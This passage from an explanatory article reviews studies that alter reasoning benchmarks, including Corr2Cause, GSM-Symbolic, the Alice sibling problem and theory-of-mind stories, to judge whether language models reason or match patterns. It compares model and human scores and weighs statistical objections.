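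After the researchers removed duplicates, Corr2Cause had 207,972 questions, including 1,162 for testing. Most have six variables, and the statement of correlations averages 424 tokens, so a typical question is much longer than the example with junk food. The models' scores in the original study come from an earlier version with the duplicates, though Jin and colleagues expect the duplicates to make little difference.

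### Accuracy, F1 and the untrained models

About 15% of the claims in the test set are true, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time. The researchers therefore used F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the true claims to which it answers "yes"). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

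| Solver | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.8 |
| Random guessing | 15.1 | 31.3 | 20.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3 Curie, which always answered "yes" | 15.2 | 100 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 | 64.6 |
| BART MNLI | 31.6 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 78.5 |

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models without training them on the task. The best was BART MNLI, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It is older and much smaller than GPT-4, which scored less than three points above a baseline that always outputs "yes".

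GPT-4's answers also seem to have depended more on the kind of claim than on the correlations. It rejected every claim that one variable directly causes another, including the true ones. A solver that refused to assume faithfulness might do the same, but GPT-4 wasn't consistently cautious. It accepted every true claim about a common cause, along with so many false ones that it was right on only 24% of common-cause claims.

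A better prompt made little difference to GPT-3.5. The researchers told it it was an expert on causal inference, gave it two solved examples and asked it to think step by step. Its F1 rose from 21.7 to 25.4, but only because it answered "yes" more often, and its precision fell slightly.

### Models trained on the test

Jin and colleagues then trained 17 models on the other questions, more than 200,000 in all, and the best reached an F1 of 94.7. To find out whether the models had learned to infer causes, they altered the test set in two ways that left the correct answers unchanged. They reworded the claims, for example by changing "directly causes" to "directly affects". Separately, they reversed the alphabet for the variable names, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

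| Trained model | Original test | Reworded claims | Reversed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

Rewording lowered the scores by up to 41 points, and reversing the letters by up to 62. Some of the new wordings may be harder for a small model. For example, "causes something else which causes B" became "influences B through some mediator(s)". Added difficulty can't explain the drop from reversed letters, because a solver that reasons from the stated correlations has exactly the same work to do.

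The researchers had chosen these edits after finding cues in the wording. Claims containing "a cause for" were false far more often than others, and so were claims containing "for D" or "for E". The program that built the graphs probably left another cue, because it drew arrows only from earlier letters to later ones. In a true claim that one variable causes another, the cause should therefore come first in the alphabet. A model could learn this rule without understanding anything about correlation, but if the letters were reversed, the cause would come second.

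This explanation partly fits RoBERTa-Large MNLI's errors after the reversal. The model's F1 fell to 45 and 29 on the two kinds of claim about indirect causes, mainly because it rejected true claims. But its F1 stayed above 70 on the other four kinds, including claims about direct causes, where the same rule should have caused errors too.

In the disputes over false-belief stories and letter strings, critics suspected that models had learned the form of a test but couldn't inspect the training data. Here the researchers had trained the models themselves, and they knew that the same models, or similar ones, scored near chance without that training. The altered versions exposed a skill that came from training on the test's format. The models didn't rely only on cues, however, since most of the trained models still scored well above 26 on both altered tests. A drop on some other altered test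 may also have a different cause, because a model can lose points for many reasons.

Training on the rules themselves may carry over better. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on symbolic examples of two general rules, one that causes pass along a chain and the other for reading independences from a graph. The training included no Corr2Cause questions, yet the model's F1 on them doubled, to eight points above GPT-4's. That score is still low, but it can't have come from cues in the test's own training questions.

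### The PC algorithm as a prompt

Other researchers gave models a method instead of training them. Statisticians have long had a procedure for such problems, the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The table shows the algorithm applied to the three-variable example with a fourth variable, D, added. D correlates with all the others, but A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D.

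| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Link every pair of variables | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D |
| Remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given other variables | A–C, B–C, C–D |
| Find unlinked pairs that share a neighbour. If they are independent without holding that neighbour fixed, it is their common effect | A → C ← B |
| Give a remaining link a direction if the opposite direction would create a new common effect or a loop | C → D |

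The last step works because an arrow from D to C would make C a common effect of A and D. A and D would then be independent unconditionally, but in the question they are independent only given C. In many problems, the direction of some links can't be determined, and the solver has to check the claim against every graph that remains possible.

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, December 2024) turns this procedure into eight prompts. Seven cover the algorithm, and the last is for judging the claim. Each prompt includes solved examples of its own step and the answers needed from earlier steps, but not the reasoning behind those answers. All five models tested did better this way than with any of the ordinary prompts, including one that simply suggested using the PC algorithm. PaLM 2's F1 score rose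 from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64.

The researchers also report accuracy close to 100% on questions with two to four variables and lower accuracy on those with five and six. The high figure means little, because the two-variable and four-variable groups contained no true claims, so a model that always answered "no" would have got every question in those groups right.

To check whether the gains depended on wording, Sgouritsa and colleagues changed the solved examples in the prompts but kept the test questions the same. PaLM 2 did as well as before when the examples used different letters, and only slightly worse when they used different wording. This is a reasonable counterpart to the original test, because in both, the model learned from one wording and had to answer in another, but they tried it on only one model. PaLM 2 also solved both of GPT-4's stories, about junk food and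 ice cream, although all its examples used letters.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models did not solve the task just by thinking for longer. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, asked Qwen3-32B for a plain yes or no and got an F1 of 32.7, about the same as BART MNLI's. The score rose to 48.3 when they asked the model to write down a graph of the stated correlations before answering.

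Instructions helped much more. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave reasoning models a single prompt listing the steps of the PC algorithm, then tried a separate prompt for each of four stages, with a program passing the results from one stage to the next. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) compared a single prompt listing the PC steps with a method in which the model first records its graph in a fixed format and then checks the claim against it.

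| Model | Steps in one prompt | Separate stages, or graph first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, average of three runs | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The highest of these scores, 88.6, is about three times GPT-4's in 2023. Sun and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, but reported its accuracy instead of F1. Its accuracy was 91% when the 64 of 1,162 runs that failed to complete were counted as errors, and about 96% when they were excluded. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among those tested and may well do better.

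Qwen3.5-27B also took the two altered tests that the trained models had failed. These results come from single runs, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Original test | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one prompt | 73.0 | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Graph first | 86.4 | 84.2 | 82.8 |

When the steps are in one prompt, the differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of the original test, on which Qwen scored from 74.6 to 81.0. The graph-first method lost at most 3.6 points, whereas the most robust of the trained models in the 2023 study lost 27 when the letters were reversed. Qwen's skill therefore does not depend much on the letters or the wording.

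Both the original and the altered questions have been public for years, so a model might have trained on all of them. Another result from Sun and colleagues makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. When they kept the graph format but replaced the PC instructions with a simple request for a causal analysis, Qwen's F1 fell from 86.4 to 36.2. If the model had memorised the test or learned its cues, removing the instructions should not have lowered its score so much.

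The instructions describe a method, but they also specify that the stated independences are complete, that they reflect the graph, and that a claim must hold in every possible graph to count as true. The original questions omit most of these specifications. Some of GPT-4's failure in 2023 may therefore have come from unclear questions, and nobody has separated that effect from the lack of a method. Jin and colleagues also report no human scores, and few people could answer a six-variable question without being taught a method.

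A model can follow instructions and still get its answer some other way, so Sun and colleagues tested whether Qwen was using the graph. For 192 questions, they hid the stated correlations and gave Qwen a different graph that reversed the right answer. Qwen changed its answer to match the new graph in 90% of cases. When they only listed the original graph's parts in a different order, it changed 1% of its answers. The fixed format also mattered. When Qwen wrote the same analysis as ordinary prose before answering, it scored 67.6, lower than with a single prompt.

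The remaining errors occurred at somewhat different steps in the two studies. In Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's tests, o3-mini found the links almost perfectly, but its F1 dropped to 95 when it worked out the remaining directions and to 84 when it judged the claim. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen nearly always judged the claim correctly once it had a valid graph. Most of its errors came from building the graph and, in a sample of 128 questions, mainly from failing to produce a usable one.

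In larger problems, much of the difficulty is keeping track of the steps. On a set of 300 questions about random seven-variable graphs, Qwen scored 28.4 with the steps in one prompt and 91.9 when it wrote the graph down first. Half of the claims in the questions are true, so always answering "yes" would have scored 67. With the single prompt, Qwen accepted only 18% of the true claims. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter version scored only 37.3 even with the graph, so writing the graph down helps only a model that can carry out the steps reliably.

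Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that neither training nor prompting can solve the general problem. Their proof treats a language model as a predictor that relies on the similarity between questions. As graphs grow, the questions for two different graphs become almost identical, so such a predictor can no longer distinguish them. They propose having the model answer simple questions about interventions while a separate program selects the most likely graph.

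But their main example does not fit Corr2Cause. They say that A → C → B and A ← C → B produce the same stated correlations but require opposite answers. Corr2Cause groups graphs that have the same correlations and counts a claim as false if it holds in only one of them, whichever graph is the real one. The scores above also don't suggest a barrier at six or seven variables, though the proof concerns what happens as graphs keep growing. Roy and Parbhoo tested that with 18,000 new questions on graphs of up to 24 variables, but the right answer to every question is "no", so a program that always rejects the claim would get a perfect score.

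## Word problems with new numbers and irrelevant details

School arithmetic problems are easy for most adults, unlike the questions in Corr2Cause. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered such problems to test whether language models reason about them or repeat solution steps from their training data. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, started from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only the four basic operations. GSM8K has been public since 2021 and developers often use it to compare models, so its questions may well have been in the training data.

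### Toys and kiwis

The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. One of these questions lists 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, and gives the total as 62 toys. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. They filled in each template 50 times, which produced 5,000 new questions that can be solved with the same steps as the originals.

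Another version, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), adds statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and the reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

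The researchers tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved problems as examples before having it work through the test problems step by step. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
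| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered most models' scores by a few points and barely lowered GPT-4o's. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant statement lowered scores far more, even for the reasoning models.

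Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. On this view, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar problems in its training data called for subtraction. In their closing section, they write more cautiously that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to true logical reasoning.

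One of their own trials fits the pattern-matching explanation badly. They showed the models eight solved versions of a question, then another version with an irrelevant statement added. A model that matched patterns could have copied the solution steps with the new numbers. Some weaker models improved a lot, but the examples made hardly any difference for others. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), an analysis published through a machine-learning conference, points out that this could mean the models are bad at matching patterns.

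### Were the smaller drops real?

That analysis mainly concerns the statistics. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions, so it is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88 of them right, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 80% to 93%. Its score of 82.1% on the new questions is within that range.

By this standard, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change with new names and numbers. Three did significantly worse and one did significantly better. Two of those four results, the largest fall and the only rise, are based on doubtful figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical scores on the new questions for the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. They do the same for the two versions of Llama 3 8B, which scored 61% and 74%. The most likely explanation is a copying error.

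The models tended to do worse as a group. In a set of seven, the largest recent model from each family, a difference this consistent would arise by chance about one time in 20. But the new questions may also have been harder. In the toy question, the template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it can't reproduce the original 62 and 14. The ICLR Blogposts analysis used a separate addition test to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right. The estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% with the template's. This 4.5-point gap is not much smaller than the model's actual drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was less than one point.

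Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for arithmetic errors and thought them unimportant. Of the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. But if a problem takes four calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by about two points, a quarter of the eight that Gemma lost.

They also reply that, on their view of reasoning, a solver that has understood a question should answer it correctly whatever the people in it are called, so any variation between renamed versions counts against the solver. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a question it had solved. They concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument is reasonable for names, since changing them leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but it shows only that a model is inconsistent, and an inconsistent model may still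 reason some of the time.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models to get the result for every question, which let them account for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change in eight models. They confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall, and when they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

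Długosz and colleagues then varied the solved examples in the prompt to look for causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, so calculation errors probably caused the drop. Large numbers hardly affected Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, and their drops disappeared when the researchers reworded the examples. The only explanation they found for these two models was patterns learned from the training data. All the models they tested are small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

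### Irrelevant or ambiguous?

The statistical objections do not apply to the results for irrelevant statements. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that all 25 models did significantly worse when problems included such statements, and called these the most interesting results in the study.

A replication from March 2026 challenged them on other grounds. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 instances of each of 100 templates. Apple had not released its irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus wrote new ones, guided by the three published examples. With these, scores fell about as far as in the original study.

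GPT-5.5 then sorted the statements by whether a sensible solver might take them into account. It classified only 117 of the 945 usable ones as clearly irrelevant. One of these mentions a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, when the customer is buying fewer. It did not include a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. On the questions with clearly irrelevant statements, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The errors were concentrated in questions that the added statement had made ambiguous.

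Better models can't explain this result, because GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, where it lost 32 points. But two language models sorted the statements, and they may have labelled as ambiguous whatever tends to confuse language models. They often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of the statements and the other 36%, although the drops were negligible either way. With a sample of 117 questions, a real drop of three or four points could also go undetected.

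Apple's published examples suggest that the original drop had more than one cause. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and some paper for $19. The task is to work out what he should pay now, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is a plain mistake because the question is about the price "now". In another, the task is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items. The intended answer includes them, but a reader could fairly wonder why the donation is mentioned at all. Without the full set of statements, nobody can tell how many errors were of each kind.

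### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The Alice problem, from *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), is to find how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The problem has no added statement that a model could misread. The researchers used four pairs of small numbers for N and M and asked each version at least 30 times.

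GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. In the second case it usually answered four, leaving out Alice. The two versions also mention the siblings in opposite orders, so the numbers may not fully explain the difference. Neither change makes the problem harder for someone who has understood it. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored far below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

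To find out which step went wrong, the researchers kept the same family but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The models did well on all three questions, and the swings between versions mostly disappeared. The answer to the question about girls is also M + 1, so the models could count Alice among the girls and add one, but they often failed to do so when they had to count from her brother's perspective.

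The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown", but the researchers write in the text that their results do not show a complete absence of reasoning, and they conclude that the reasoning is fragile. When the larger models answered correctly, their written steps were usually correct too. The researchers' conclusion fits the evidence better than the subtitle does, since a model that could not reason about the family at all should not have solved one version nearly every time.

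The Alice problem also shows how quickly a published test can lose its value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the problem became public, and solved nearly every version. It did badly on a closely related problem that was still unpublished: Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, so how many brothers does Alice have? Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, suspect that the original problem had entered the model's training data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, it also scored high on the original and low on the related one. This shows that contamination could produce Claude's results, but not that it did, and a month is a short time for a new problem to reach a model's training data.

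### Reasoning models and Alice's friends

For reasoning models, the researchers replaced the family with friends. Alice has three male and six female friends, they are all friends with each other, and they have no other friends. The question is how many female friends one of the male friends has. The table compares average scores on six versions of this problem with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems.

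| Model | Alice's friends | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 69.8% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.8% | 97.3% |
| o1-mini | 52.9% | 90.0% |
| R1, distilled 32B version | 0.3% | 94.3% |

The larger reasoning models clearly did better than ordinary language models, but most still scored much higher on some versions than on others. OpenAI's o1-preview was the main exception. It was also nearly perfect on a harder problem about Alice's cousins, on which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20%.

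o3-mini got more than 90% right on one version of a problem about two overlapping groups of colleagues and less than 10% on another, although the versions differ only in one number. The problem is longer and less natural, so some of the failures may come from misreading who belongs to which group. But a misreading should not depend so heavily on the number. The newest OpenAI model in the study is o3-mini, from January 2025, so the results don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still have this weakness.

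### River crossings with no solution

In June 2025, Apple researchers, including several from the *GSM-Symbolic* team, argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They used four kinds of puzzle, including river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy fell to zero.

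VentureBeat described a rebuttal that the researcher Alex Lawsen wrote with the language model Claude Opus 4. According to the rebuttal, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but Apple scored the models' answers to them as failures. Lawsen also objected that a Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes more than 32,000 moves, too many for the models to write out. The models solved much larger towers when they could answer with a short program that generates the moves. The objection about length explains only the failures on the largest towers, and an unsolvable puzzle provides no evidence for or against a model's ability to reason.

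### What models later did in mathematics

Mirzadeh and colleagues were writing about the models of 2024, but they doubted that worked examples or fine-tuning would easily fix the weakness. They also thought their results suggested that more training data would not help, and they called for research into systems that could reason formally.

Two years later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal, and this proof meets that definition. The proof was new, so the models could not have copied it from their training data. They may have combined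 steps from earlier proofs, but mathematicians do this too, and choosing and fitting together the right steps is a large part of mathematical reasoning.

The proof therefore refutes any general claim that language models cannot reason. It is weak evidence about whether Gemma 2 or GPT-4o reasoned in 2024, because the newer models were trained differently. It also doesn't show that the newer models are reliable on easy questions. A search for a proof can succeed after many failed attempts because a computer can check the result, whereas every failure counts in the Alice test.

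## Control experiments with people and with finer edits

A model may fail an altered test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because the alteration made the test unclear or added an unintended demand. To distinguish these explanations, some researchers gave the altered tests to people. Others made further small changes to the tests, one at a time, to find where the models went wrong.

### Five tests for models and people

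*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest version of Llama 2 with people on five psychological tests. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. Follow-up experiments brought the number of participants to 1,907.

Most of these tests require more than keeping track of a moved object. In one of the "strange stories", Jim knows that his brother Simon never tells the truth. Simon has hidden Jim's ping-pong paddle either in the cupboard or under the bed, and says it is under the bed. The solver has to explain why Jim will look in the cupboard. The table compares the models' results with people's.

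| Test | What the solver has to work out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where someone will look for an object moved in their absence | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Whether a speaker means what they say | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | What a speaker is indirectly asking for | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Why a character says or does something | Better | Same | Worse |
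| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4's lead was clear on the strange stories but barely statistically significant on irony and hinting. To check for contamination, the researchers wrote new items for the four publicly available tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals. They consider this a weak check for the false-belief and faux pas tests, where every story follows the same plan.

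### People fail two of the four edits

A reviewer made the same objection more forcefully in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), complaining that the new false-belief stories kept the old plot. In the reviewer's alternative, Anna leaves her purse with Beth and goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking out their concert tickets, but moves them to another pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the old pocket. The reviewer guessed that psychologists who had read too many such stories and were skimming might make the same mistake.

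Strachan and colleagues responded by testing Ullman's four edits to the cat story on people as well as models. They applied each edit to three stories, about a cat, a carton of juice and some chocolate biscuits. Each of 757 people answered a question about one story, either edited or standard, and each model responded to every story 15 times.

People did well when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and when that person had announced the move beforehand. But they failed the stories with transparent containers and those in which the object was "on" something instead of "in" it. Like the models, they tended to answer that the character would look where he or she had left the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed both of these kinds of story, and also the one with the announced move.

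Ullman had assumed that the edits would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but he was wrong about two of the four. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) notes that in those two stories the character can learn the truth only after coming back into the room, while in the other two the relevant person knows it before returning. Someone who reads "where will he look for the cat?" as asking where he would look first may therefore choose the old place.

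The "on" stories state that the character looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out of their story about a flower, which seemed a possible reason that some reasoning models failed it. But people failed the "on" stories with the sentence included, so its absence is probably not the whole explanation. On stories about moved objects, the reasoning models in De Haan and colleagues' study did badly only on the two edits that people failed, so their errors were more like people's than GPT-4's errors had been.

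The announced move is stronger evidence against GPT-4 because people could solve it. In one version, Mia texts Lucy that she will move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her, so Lucy should look in the fridge. But the evidence conflicts, because an earlier GPT-4 mostly passed a similar edit in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

The reviewer was not persuaded that human errors excuse the models' errors, since people might fail for different reasons, and thought the models did much worse in any case. Strachan and colleagues had also argued that the edits require knowledge of physical properties and space, which has nothing to do with theory of mind. The reviewer replied that the original stories also require such knowledge, because the solver has to know that people can't see into a room they have left.

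Both points are fair, but the human scores still weaken the case against the models. If people also fail a story, a model's failure on it can't show that the model lacks an ability people have.

How strongly the shared errors support the claim that models have a theory of mind depends on what having one means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* distinguishes giving the same answers as people from reaching them by the same computation. GPT-4's usual answer about the transparent containers meets the first standard, since people tended to give it too, but this agreement is weak evidence that it meets the second. People may have skimmed a plot they thought they knew, while GPT-4 may have followed a script from its training data, and either process would lead to the same answer.

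### Familiar content misleads people too

People are also inconsistent in logic, where the right answer is less open to dispute. The argument "all students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors" is invalid, because the readers who are professors may not include any students. If "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", the argument is still invalid, but people are much more likely to accept it because the conclusion sounds true. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

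For *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new arguments of this kind and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched common sense. Even among arguments of the same type, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models.

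They also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. To test the rule, the solver has to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", although the logic is the same.

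The people in this study did no better overall than if they had picked two cards at random. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models generally did better than people, and they also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. When they made mistakes, people more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while the models more often chose the card that corresponds to the F, which can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

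Altered tests often remove or contradict familiar content, so these results affect how to interpret the resulting drops in performance. GPT-4, for example, did worse on logical arguments when Wu and colleagues used premises that defy common sense. If people who show this kind of drop still count as reasoning, the drop does not rule out reasoning in models. It also does not show that models reason as people do. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or may have learned, as people might, that believable conclusions are usually true.

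The bias persists in some newer models, but writing out the steps (a chain of thought) can nearly remove it. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured how much more accurate a model is when common sense points to the right answer, on a scale from 0 (common sense makes no difference) to 1 (it decides every answer). When Qwen3-14B answered directly, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". Its overall bias was 0.213 when it answered directly and 0.014 with a chain of thought. Direct answers can therefore greatly understate a model's ability to separate logic from common sense.

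### One inference at a time

Human scores can show that an altered test is unfair, but not why a model failed it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated why models fail the story with a transparent container and a false label. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it.

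To reach this answer, a solver has to infer that Anna can see into the container, looks at it, and recognises the ice cream. Pi and colleagues wrote versions that stated one or more of these steps. If a model did better when a step was stated, it had probably been failing to infer that step. They used 14 stories and asked each model about every version 20 times.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
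|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
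| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing would score 50%, so both models clearly favoured the label in the unchanged story. Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Kosinski had suggested that GPT-3.5 might have failed Ullman's version because it did not understand transparency, and Keller and Eisenmann link such failures to language models never having seen a transparent bag. If the models had lacked only the knowledge that people can see into such a container, stating it should have helped.

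Stating that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score but left it below chance. GPT-4 did about as well as on Kosinski's unedited stories of this type only when the story also stated that she recognises what is inside. It improved or already had a perfect score on 13 of the 14 stories.

The last two rows are follow-up checks, which the researchers designed after seeing the main results. They test whether the 90% score came from the extra words between the label and the question, or from the mention of Anna's mind. "Recognises what it says" is just as long and scored 27%, and "visualises what is inside" also refers to her mind and scored 56%. Both scored higher than the unchanged story, so length and the mental verb may account for some of the gain, but not most of it.

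### What "recognises" gives away

The successful edit adds that Anna recognises what is inside, which tells the solver that she knows it is ice cream. That is most of what the solver was supposed to work out about her mind. The solver still has to set the label aside and infer from her delight that she loves ice cream, but no longer has to infer what she knows from what she sees. GPT-4 could therefore use a statement about someone's knowledge (90%), but it often failed to get from "she looks at the see-through container" to "she knows what is in it" (40%).

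This result counts against the defence that the edited stories test something other than theory of mind. Stating only the physical fact, that anyone can see inside, did not help GPT-4. The step it most needed help with was from seeing to knowing, which many psychologists count as part of theory of mind and which Pi and colleagues themselves call arguably crucial. They conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than matching patterns but have a less robust theory of mind than people.

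They argue that pattern matching can't explain the success, because the successful version looks no more like Kosinski's stories than the failed one does. That rules out resemblance to familiar stories, but not other simple methods. A model that named whatever the character last paid attention to would choose the ice cream when she recognises what is inside, and the jam when she recognises what the label says. GPT-4's scores of 90% and 27% fit this rule as well as they fit an understanding of her beliefs. The 56% for "visualises" fits the rule less well, though the word is odd here, since someone can visualise jam while looking at ice cream.

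Pi and colleagues did not give their versions to people. They cite Strachan and colleagues as evidence that people also struggle with this story when the container is transparent, but the participants in that study read stories about moved objects, without labels. Anna is already paying attention to the container when she reads its label, so people may find her story easier. Until someone tests people on these versions, it is unclear whether GPT-4's 20% is far below the human score.

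### Did Lisa know that the curtains were new?

GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is "no", and in every story on this test the speaker is supposed not to know the crucial fact.

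GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually answered that the story did not give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

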